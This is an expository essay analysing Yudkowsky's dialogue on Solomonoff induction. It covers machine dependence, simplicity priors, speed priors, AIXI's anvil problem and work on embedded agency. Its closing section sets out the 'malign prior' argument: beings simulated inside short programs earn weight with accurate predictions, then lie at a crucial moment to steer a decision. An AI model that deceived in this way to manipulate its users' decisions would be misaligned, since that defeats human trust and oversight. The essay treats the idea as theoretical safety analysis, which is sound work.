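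Neth accepts this reply for the sake of argument, and also accepts that people could approximate the uncomputable ideal with computable methods. The dilemma is that a defender cannot use both replies together. By Putnam's argument, each computable probability rule gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and two such rules may do this to different sequences.

For example, one predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin toss, while another starts with even odds between a fair coin and a source that prints only 0s. After ten 0s, the second predictor gives another 0 a probability of more than 99.9%. The first still gives it 50% after a billion. Predictors that a computer can run can therefore disagree forever, even where the disagreement would fade between two ideal predictors.

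A defender could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would build in an assumption about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. They could also say that the approximation is only a tool for reporting the reasoner's real, uncomputable prior, but Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can have such a prior.

As in Blaine's example, Laplace's rule overtakes blind on schedule in any mixture that contains both. But an approximation has to leave some programs out. If it excludes programs longer than a million bits, and the machine gives two-billion-bit codes to every program that beats blind, the mixture contains none of them and blind keeps its lead forever.

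### Averaging over machines

If no single machine deserves to be the standard, one could try averaging over them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines such an average:

P_H(x) = Σᵢ H(Uᵢ) × P_Uᵢ(x)

Here P_Uᵢ(x) is the probability that the Solomonoff prior on machine Uᵢ assigns to x. The weights H(Uᵢ) are positive and sum to at most 1. Young's August 2026 theorem implies that every such average is itself a Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior can be written as such an average. Averaging the averages gives another Solomonoff prior, so Ashley's meta-machines never lead to a neutral one. As Young says, the result depends on the weights H in the same way that the original method depends on the machine.

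The average is still useful because it limits the loss from choosing a bad machine. By the dominance argument, its log loss exceeds that of any machine U in it by at most −log₂ H(U) bits. If each of the world's seven billion people (Ashley's figure) proposed a machine and all the machines had equal weight, the average's loss would exceed the best machine's by at most 33 bits. That is trivial over a lifetime of data, but it is more than enough to get a single question about Canada badly wrong.

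Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive the weights from the machines themselves, on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. The paper studies a random process in which universal computers keep emulating one another. If the process settled into stable long-run probabilities for the computers, those would be natural weights that nobody had to choose. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over the set of all computers, and argues that the reason for the failure suggests every other attempt must fail too. Limiting the process to a subclass of computers can remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine, but then someone has to choose the subclass.

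Blaine looks to physics for his own "prior over priors", saying that a reasonable machine should need few wheels and gears to build under our universe's laws. Ashley asks about someone who doubts that our physics is a good guide to what is complicated. Blaine answers that this person could keep doubting only by assigning a probability below 2^(−1,000,000) to the idea that simple machines built from a universe's physics can predict that universe well. Otherwise, a megabit of data would change the person's mind. This assumes that each bit of data provides about one bit of evidence for the physics-based machine over the alternative.

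People learned the laws of physics by induction, so a new mind cannot appeal to them to choose its first machine. Physics does not pick out a single machine either, because the ranking of machines by simplicity depends on whether we count gears, transistors or molecules.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. But the paper also suggests six alternatives based on energy and action (energy multiplied by time), so one must still choose a measure. Özkural reports that Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff regarded subjectivity as necessary to the method.

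### Why complex hypotheses must become improbable

Blaine also argues that logic alone requires some preference for simplicity, whatever the machine. The argument works for any measure of complexity that puts a finite number of hypotheses at each level. Each hypothesis gets a positive probability, following Cromwell's rule that nobody should give a possibility a probability of exactly zero. The total cannot exceed 1, so at most 99 hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more. Any hypothesis more complex than all of these has a probability below 1%. The same reasoning works for one in a million or any other threshold, so the probabilities must approach zero as complexity grows.

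The argument is valid, but it settles very little. Suppose there is one hypothesis at each level of complexity, from H₁ upwards:

| Prior | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ | H₅ | H₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Swapped pairs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/32 |

Both rows continue in the same way, and the probabilities in each add up to 1 and approach zero. In the second row, H₂ is twice as probable as H₁, H₄ is twice as probable as H₃, and so on forever. Another prior could reverse the order of the first billion hypotheses and favour simplicity only after that. Scientists compare only a finite number of theories, and the argument never implies that the simpler of two theories is more probable.

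Ashley points out that the argument doesn't use computational simplicity. Any way of counting complications would give the same conclusion, "even if it went by surface wheels and gears". Counting the letters in an English sentence would make "God did it" a very simple hypothesis. Blaine replies "Well, maybe" and credits Yudkowsky with inventing or reinventing the argument while thinking about Solomonoff induction, which does not answer the objection.

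Blaine adds that Yudkowsky knows of no earlier source, but work that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys began in 1921 is a close predecessor. They treated the possible laws of physics as an infinite list and argued that the prior probabilities of these laws have to form a convergent series, with simpler laws earlier in the list.

### Galaxies and quantum branches

Ashley asks for cases in which the computational definition matters. Blaine says that when the Andromeda galaxy was a hazy patch in a telescope, people used Occam's razor against the idea that it was a distant galaxy, because so many extra stars would multiply entities beyond necessity. He answers that a theory is penalized for lines of code, but not for memory or running time. Each new line is a choice among alternatives that have to share the available probability. A loop that makes a hundred billion stars needs hardly more code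 than one that makes ten. Ashley adds that the theory doesn't have to specify where each star is, because the probability of seeing a haze is a sum over all the arrangements that would produce one.

Extra objects do add to the program's length once it has to predict what one observer sees, because a program that computes a whole universe also needs instructions for where in it to look. Blaine himself makes this point earlier, about a library of all possible books. A tiny program can print the whole library, but picking out one book takes about as much information as the book contains.

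The number of bits needed to single out a location grows slowly with the number of candidates, which helps Blaine's case. Picking one galaxy among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, and fewer if several places offer the same view, because their weights add up. The character "Eliezer" whispers a related reservation, that the theory may need a "leverage prior" to handle the hypothesis of being one particular agent inside a huge computation.

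Blaine applies the same rule to quantum mechanics. In many-worlds versions of the theory, every possible outcome of a measurement continues to exist in its own branch. Collapse versions add a rule that removes all but one. Some people object to the unseen branches as extra entities. Blaine replies that simplicity depends only on the length of the code, and that removing the branches adds a line of code even though it saves memory and running time.

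Locating the observer matters more here. After 1,000 measurements with two equally likely outcomes, there are 2^1000 branches, and it takes 1,000 bits to specify the one an observer has seen. A collapse program that gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 also loses 1,000 bits, so the theories are equal in this respect. But the many-worlds program also needs code to select branches with the right probabilities, which does much the same job as the collapse rule. Blaine is right that the number of worlds is no objection to many-worlds. But to show that its program is shorter, someone would have to write out both programs in full, including the part that picks out the observer's data.

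### Rainbows

Blaine's remaining example is that diffraction explains rainbows more simply than divine intervention does. A reader's comment on Arbital points out that the process is refraction, in which light bends as it enters and leaves a raindrop, and different colours bend by different amounts. The correction does not affect the argument. A short program can simulate the optics, but a mind with anger, memory and plans would need a very long one, even though a child can understand the story that Jehovah put rainbows in the sky and most people learn the physics much later.

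Ashley objects that Abraham Lincoln's brain had a hundred trillion synapses, yet nobody looks for a simple mechanical rule to replace him in history. Once a program can model human minds, adding another humanlike mind requires only the code for the differences. Blaine agrees that he may have to "retreat from that example somewhat", and counts this reuse of code as another merit of Solomonoff induction. He still makes the narrower point that an explanation is not improbable just because it takes a long time to teach.

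The optical explanation also benefits from reuse, because a program that already predicts lenses and prisms needs little extra code for raindrops. It gives high probability to specific facts, such as the order of a rainbow's colours and the size of its arc. A program with a wilful god spreads its probability over many possible signs in the sky, unless it also includes the optics. After Ashley's objection, the case against Jehovah therefore depends more on how well each program predicts than on its length.

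### Charging for running time

Some measures of complexity do charge for running time. Rathmanner and Hutter define Levin complexity, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, as

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log time(p) }

The minimum is over all programs p that print x. With a base-2 logarithm, doubling the running time adds one bit. The time penalty makes the measure computable, because a search can abandon a program once its running time has pushed its total above that of a program already known to print x. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior similarly approximates the Solomonoff prior by limiting time.

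Blaine objects that the Speed Prior and what he calls Levin search have "no fundamental epistemic justification" and assign "probability zero to quantum mechanics". He assumes that an ordinary computer needs exponentially more time to simulate a quantum computer. Simulating a million qubits (quantum bits) would then take something like 2^1,000,000 steps. The penalty is the logarithm of the number of steps, so it would be about a million bits.

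Ashley's paraphrase, "nearly zero", is more accurate, because 2^(−1,000,000) is still positive. Blaine used the same figure earlier for a prejudice that a megabit of data could overcome. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, far less than the 75 megabytes of excess loss that Blaine tolerated when he compared the mixture with a baby.

In practice the evidence might arrive slowly, because a rival program could predict ordinary quantum experiments with fast approximations and fail only on a working million-qubit computer. Until someone built one, a person with this prior would be almost certain that it could not work. Blaine's good reason for calling that overconfident comes from what people already know about quantum physics. His complaint about justification also applies to his own prior, because he has not shown why the universe should have a short program any more than why it should have a fast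 one.

### Dominance without simplicity

Twice in the dialogue, Ashley tells Blaine that he has drawn a lesson from Solomonoff induction without using computational simplicity. Sterkenburg makes a similar criticism of the theory as a whole. The method provably learns every computable pattern, and this follows from dominance, which needs only a positive weight for each hypothesis. Swapping the weights in pairs, as in the table, would preserve the result, as would giving half the total weight to a single million-bit program.

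The link between short and probable also depends on how the prior is described. In the usual description, a universal machine is fed fair coin tosses, which makes shorter inputs more likely. But Sterkenburg cites a theorem that biased coin tosses, fed to suitable machines, produce exactly the same set of priors. If the coin gives 1 with probability 0.9, the input 1111 has a probability of about 66%, and the shorter input 00 only 1%.

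Sterkenburg adds that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable sequences have shorter descriptions. Every predictor therefore favours simplicity by some measure, and the advice to prefer simple hypotheses means little until someone specifies the code. In practice, it matters a great deal whether a good hypothesis has a 200-bit or a two-billion-bit code. But the theorems give no reason to think that the programs with the largest weights will predict our world best.

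## A predictor that stands outside the world it predicts

By the last part of the dialogue, Ashley accepts that program length is probably as good a measure of simplicity as any substitute a person could invent. Ashley's remaining doubts are about the method as a whole, and Ashley argues these more successfully.

### Good reasoning inside the programs

Ashley thinks about gravity, or about a mother, by building explanations from parts, not by adding one more line to a giant program. Each part suggests others. For example, someone who has a mother probably has a father too. Blaine answers that the mixture already contains a copy of Ashley thinking exactly that.

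Ashley replies that this puts the good reasoning inside one of the programs, when the question was how to reason well. Natural selection produced human minds, but population genetics, the mathematics of how genes spread, does not explain how intelligence works. Similarly, a rule that promotes programs containing good reasoning need not explain good reasoning. After a long pause, Blaine agrees that Solomonoff induction may be something that "bootstraps to good epistemology", and adds that it also leaves out the distinction between logical truths and facts about the world.

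This is Blaine's largest concession, because he began by offering Solomonoff's program as the way to do epistemology with unlimited computing power. He still claims that the outer rule inspires good advice, and improvises a list of 17 maxims. One is that simplicity and fit to the evidence can both be measured in bits, so a reasoner can trade one against the other. Another is to predict with all the explanations instead of only the best one. A third is that a consequence of simple, well-supported rules deserves no extra penalty for seeming weird.

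The last maxim is that an epistemology shouldn't have rules that are unnecessary for Solomonoff induction or something like it. Ashley objects that a good rule might arise inside the promoted programs without appearing in the method that promotes them. Blaine's own example is such a rule, so he can't consistently keep both the concession and the maxim.

Richard Ngo posted this exchange on LessWrong because it resembled an objection in his essay *Against Strong Bayesianism*. He had argued that an ideal Bayesian simulates every logically possible universe, which is different from thinking. If the two only give the same answers in the limit, studying one should teach us little about the other. Both characters accept a version of this, so Ngo concluded he was closer to Yudkowsky than he had thought. They still differed on what to do next, since Ashley wants a better formalism and Ngo was more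 excited about studying how intelligence works in practice, though the dialogue moved him slightly toward Ashley's view.

### The wine and the anvil

Ashley's second objection starts from empathy. People learn to predict others partly by using their own brains as models, and Solomonoff's formula has no equivalent. More generally, the formula assumes a "hard, Cartesian wall" between the reasoner and its surroundings. René Descartes thought of the mind as a separate substance that receives impressions from the material world. In Solomonoff induction, every hypothesis is a program that supplies observations, and the reasoner who weighs the programs stands outside them all. Ashley instead believes in one simple physical universe that includes Ashley.

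In the dialogue on Arbital, Ashley wonders whether a Solomonoff inductor could make either of two inferences that people can make. A person who drinks wine and notices a change of mood can infer that moods depend on matter that alcohol can affect. A person can also predict that they would stop seeing and feeling anything if an anvil were dropped on their head.

Blaine replies with the dominance bound. If treating the predictor as part of the universe improves predictions, the mixture contains programs that do this, and they will soon gain weight. The Cartesian wall therefore can't lead to an endless run of wrong predictions.

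This is a fairly good answer for the wine. If the data include a record of moods, a program that simulates alcohol acting on neurons will predict the change after each glass, and will outweigh programs that assign each change a low probability. But the bound assumes that the sum over programs is computed correctly. If someone spills the wine on the machine that computes it, the predictions may change in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

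Yudkowsky had taken Ashley's side long before he wrote the dialogue. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses reasoners that cannot locate their own computations in the physical world. In a comment on that February post, Yudkowsky wrote that "it is Solomonoff induction itself which will not work as a conceptual foundation". He thought any system that modifies itself would require a replacement, because it needs a model of how it works. He and Bensinger used the term "naturalized induction" for the search for this replacement, which meant working out how a reasoner that is a physical part of the world should form beliefs about that world and itself.

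### What no data can correct

Most of the debate has been about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, because a mistaken belief about anvils matters more to something that can pick one up. At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the percepts, with shorter programs weighted more heavily as before. Let ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) be the mixture's probability for a series of percepts, given the actions. The value of a policy π over m steps is then

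V(π) = Σₜ Σ rₜ × ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The first sum runs over the steps from 1 to m, and the second runs over every sequence of t percepts, with the policy π determining the actions. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI would never treat its own death as a real possibility. The post is a conversation between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests that AIXI should learn to stay away from a cliff if its trainers punish it more the closer it gets. Bensinger answers that this teaches AIXI only what its trainers consider dangerous. AIXI might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom, or notice that punishments stop when no one is near the button that delivers them.

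Xia then proposes adding a special symbol for death, which nothing may follow, or allowing programs that halt. Bensinger replies that a program with a rule for stopping is longer than one that fits the same past data and continues. AIXI has never seen its own data stop, so it has no evidence to offset the extra length.

A commenter, Cyan, doubted that the simpler programs would be the ones that keep predicting a view of the laboratory after an anvil hits the camera. Cyan argued that, after enough data, the shortest surviving programs should be ones that simulate physics and read off the signal from one camera. These programs already predict what an anvil does to a camera. To keep predicting the view, they would need an exception for that one camera, which would make them longer. Bensinger thought that simpler programs would match the realistic ones on all past data and differ only afterwards.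 Nobody wrote out the competing programs, so both sides relied on intuition about their lengths.

Another commenter, itaibn0, imagined AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. It could learn this from experience and avoid further losses. An anonymous AIXI specialist, whose comments Bensinger posted, went further and denied any important difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with the worst possible reward. AIXI does consider programs that predict endless "black" with that reward.

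These replies are enough to reject the claim that AIXI could never act as though it were mortal. Blaine's answer to Ashley still fails, because log loss penalizes only predictions about data that arrive. A program that predicts more observations after the anvil falls and one that predicts none have equal losses until it falls. If the second program is right, no later observation penalizes the first. The inductor therefore stays within its loss bound while wrongly expecting more observations.

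The same gap affects actions the agent never takes. Suppose two programs have made the same predictions so far, but one predicts that pulling a lever will bring a large reward and the other predicts an explosion. If the second has enough weight, AIXI never pulls the lever. Its predictions may be perfect at every step, but it never gets the reward. Ashley remarks early in the dialogue that what a robot sees will depend on its choices, and by the end calls this a "dangling question".

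The commenter V_V thought the anvil problem applied to anything that learns by trial and error when some errors are irreversible. Cyan pointed out that small children would often get themselves killed if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design might be necessary but not sufficient. Humans have an advantage over a new AIXI because evolution gave them some of their fears in advance. Programmers could also give a machine prior knowledge, but its safety would then depend more on that knowledge than on Solomonoff's theorem.

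Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, commented that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. In Wyeth's summary of Hutter's view, an agent with a camera can build a model of its hardware by watching its own hand write, though it might never model the part that produces and stores its action signals.

### Reading the missing probability as death

Wyeth also objected that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, even without halting programs, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. These programs are why the Solomonoff prior is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of the possible next bits can sum to less than 1. On this reading, if the two possible next bits have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no bit will come.

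In the formula for V, a history that has ended adds no further rewards, so AIXI values death at zero. Suppose it can earn 0.5 a step for 100 steps, or drop the anvil for a single reward of 1. Survival is worth 50 and the anvil is worth 1, so AIXI survives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, survival is worth −50 and the anvil is worth 0, so AIXI drops it. If all histories were equally long, the subtraction would not change AIXI's choice.

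The reading lets AIXI represent an ending, but it doesn't connect that ending to the anvil. The missing probability comes from programs that stop printing. A program that simulates physics doesn't stop when a simulated camera breaks, because the rest of its universe continues. Bensinger made the related point in the comments that a halting program describes everything ending, whereas people expect the world to go on without them.

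Blaine's version of the rule doesn't allow this reading. It rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, which in effect assumes that there will be a next bit.

### When the inductor's own choices are part of the data

Blaine faces another difficulty if the world contains a Solomonoff inductor. The inductor's predictions are uncomputable, so a world in which someone acts on them will in general be uncomputable too, and no program in the mixture will describe it exactly. Limiting the programs' length and running time doesn't help. Bensinger notes that AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, is larger than any of the programs it considers. The dominance bound still holds in such a world, but all the programs it compares the mixture with are wrong.

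*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence to predict. It shows that joint AIXI can fail even in a simple environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some uncomputable series of actions, the mixture never settles on the right answer, and the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts tends to zero.

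This is compatible with dominance. Suppose a short program treats each action as a coin toss and then copies it. The mixture's total loss can't exceed this program's by more than a constant, but the total covers actions and percepts together. The mixture can make up for any amount of loss on the percepts by predicting the actions better than a coin would. Blaine's bound therefore doesn't limit the loss on the particular predictions an agent needs.

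The failure disappears if the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, as in Blaine's formula. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns any deterministic environment of this kind, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance in them, but the question is open. Together, the two theorems imply that the original mixture fails because it keeps giving substantial probability to there being no percept at all, not because it expects the wrong percept. Rescaling removes that probability, which is the only feature of the mixture that could represent death.

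Wyeth and Hutter chose the series of actions to be as unhelpful as possible. Joint AIXI might never choose such a series itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

### Putting the reasoner back into the world

When Yudkowsky's dialogue moved to LessWrong, its closing note referred readers to *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (Yudkowsky had earlier promised a section on "naturalistic reflection"). *Embedded Agency* mostly describes problems rather than solving them. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it models and made of the same material. It has to compare actions when it will take only one, trust successors that may be smarter than it is, and keep its own parts from working against it. AIXI avoids all of these difficulties because it is outside the world it models.

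Bensinger suggested splitting each hypothesis in two. One part would describe a physical universe, and the other, a "bridge hypothesis", would specify which physical events in it correspond to the reasoner's experiences. The reasoner would favour simple universes joined to simple bridges. He admitted that this was informal and might have flaws that nobody could see yet. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, thought it might already have solved the problem. Under that theory, an agent searches each possible universe for the things that depend logically on its own output, so it can see that dropping the anvil would leave it with less influence. Yudkowsky replied that the theory helped with one aspect but left others open, such as which universes to consider and how an agent finds itself in them.

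Reflective oracles address the problem of a predictor that is too complex for its own hypotheses. Such an oracle answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output will probably be 1, and then output the opposite. This trick defeats every computable predictor, but the oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and a prediction of one half is correct. An AIXI with a reflective oracle is no more complex than the worlds it considers, which can include other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach "excellent", partly because a computation can approximate one such oracle in the limit. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing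 power, so it's unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, including the agent's behaviour. They prove that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so several such agents can learn to predict one another correctly. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always connects the agent's behaviour with its environment's, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

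The connection affects how the agents act in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues thus directly answer Ashley's complaint about empathy, because an agent's knowledge of itself now helps it predict others. But being able to predict its own actions doesn't mean an agent can predict damage to the machine that chooses them.

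Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and which computations are running in it, and the agent's goals are about those computations instead of a stream of rewards. The agent is one of the computations, so a world without it is an ordinary possibility. The original theory restricts goals in an odd way, because an agent can never count it as bad that a computation is running. Wyeth and Hutter leave the theory out of their comparison because they consider it too distant from AIXI. They are also unsure whether the most literal form of embedding, Orseau and Ring's model of an agent as a stretch of bits on the universe's tape, assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

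### Reasoners inside the short programs

Blaine is confident that the mixture would beat Terence Tao, partly because a short program might simulate a vast civilization. Graham's number is enormous but has a short definition, so such a program could run a simple universe for that many steps. Blaine would be surprised if no machine with fewer than a thousand states could get superb predictions from the beings who evolve there, but he sees no obvious way to give them an incentive to predict well.

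Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, turned this gap into an argument against trusting the prior, and Mark Xu set it out at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some beings in such universes might work out that reasoners elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for their own universe to print, in some easily specified place, a copy of the data one of those reasoners is seeing. Their program would gain weight as long as its predictions were accurate. At a crucial moment, they could print a false prediction to steer the decision.

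The manipulators' program can influence the predictions only if it isn't much longer than the honest one, which simulates the reasoner's real universe and specifies where in it the data come from. The honest program may need many bits to single out one camera among all the possible sources of data. The manipulators can concentrate on places where someone is about to base a large decision on the prior, so their program may need fewer bits to specify the source.

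The usual reply is that dominance limits the damage. Suppose the manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so it starts with about a million times the weight. Each time it gives 99% probability to the wrong bit while the honest program gives 99% to the right one, it loses about 6.6 bits of that lead, so three such predictions use up almost all of it.

That is reassuring for a reasoner who makes millions of small predictions, but one lie may be enough if it persuades someone to switch on a dangerous machine. The manipulators would lose nothing by lying about what follows the anvil, because no later data would expose the lie. They also may not have a lead at all, since that depends on the universal machine and on program lengths that nobody has worked out.

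Blaine refuses to penalize running time, which makes the problem worse. With Levin's logarithmic penalty, his civilization would have practically no weight, because even the logarithm of Graham's number is too large to write out. For a more modest civilization that needed 2^200 steps, the penalty would be only 200 bits.
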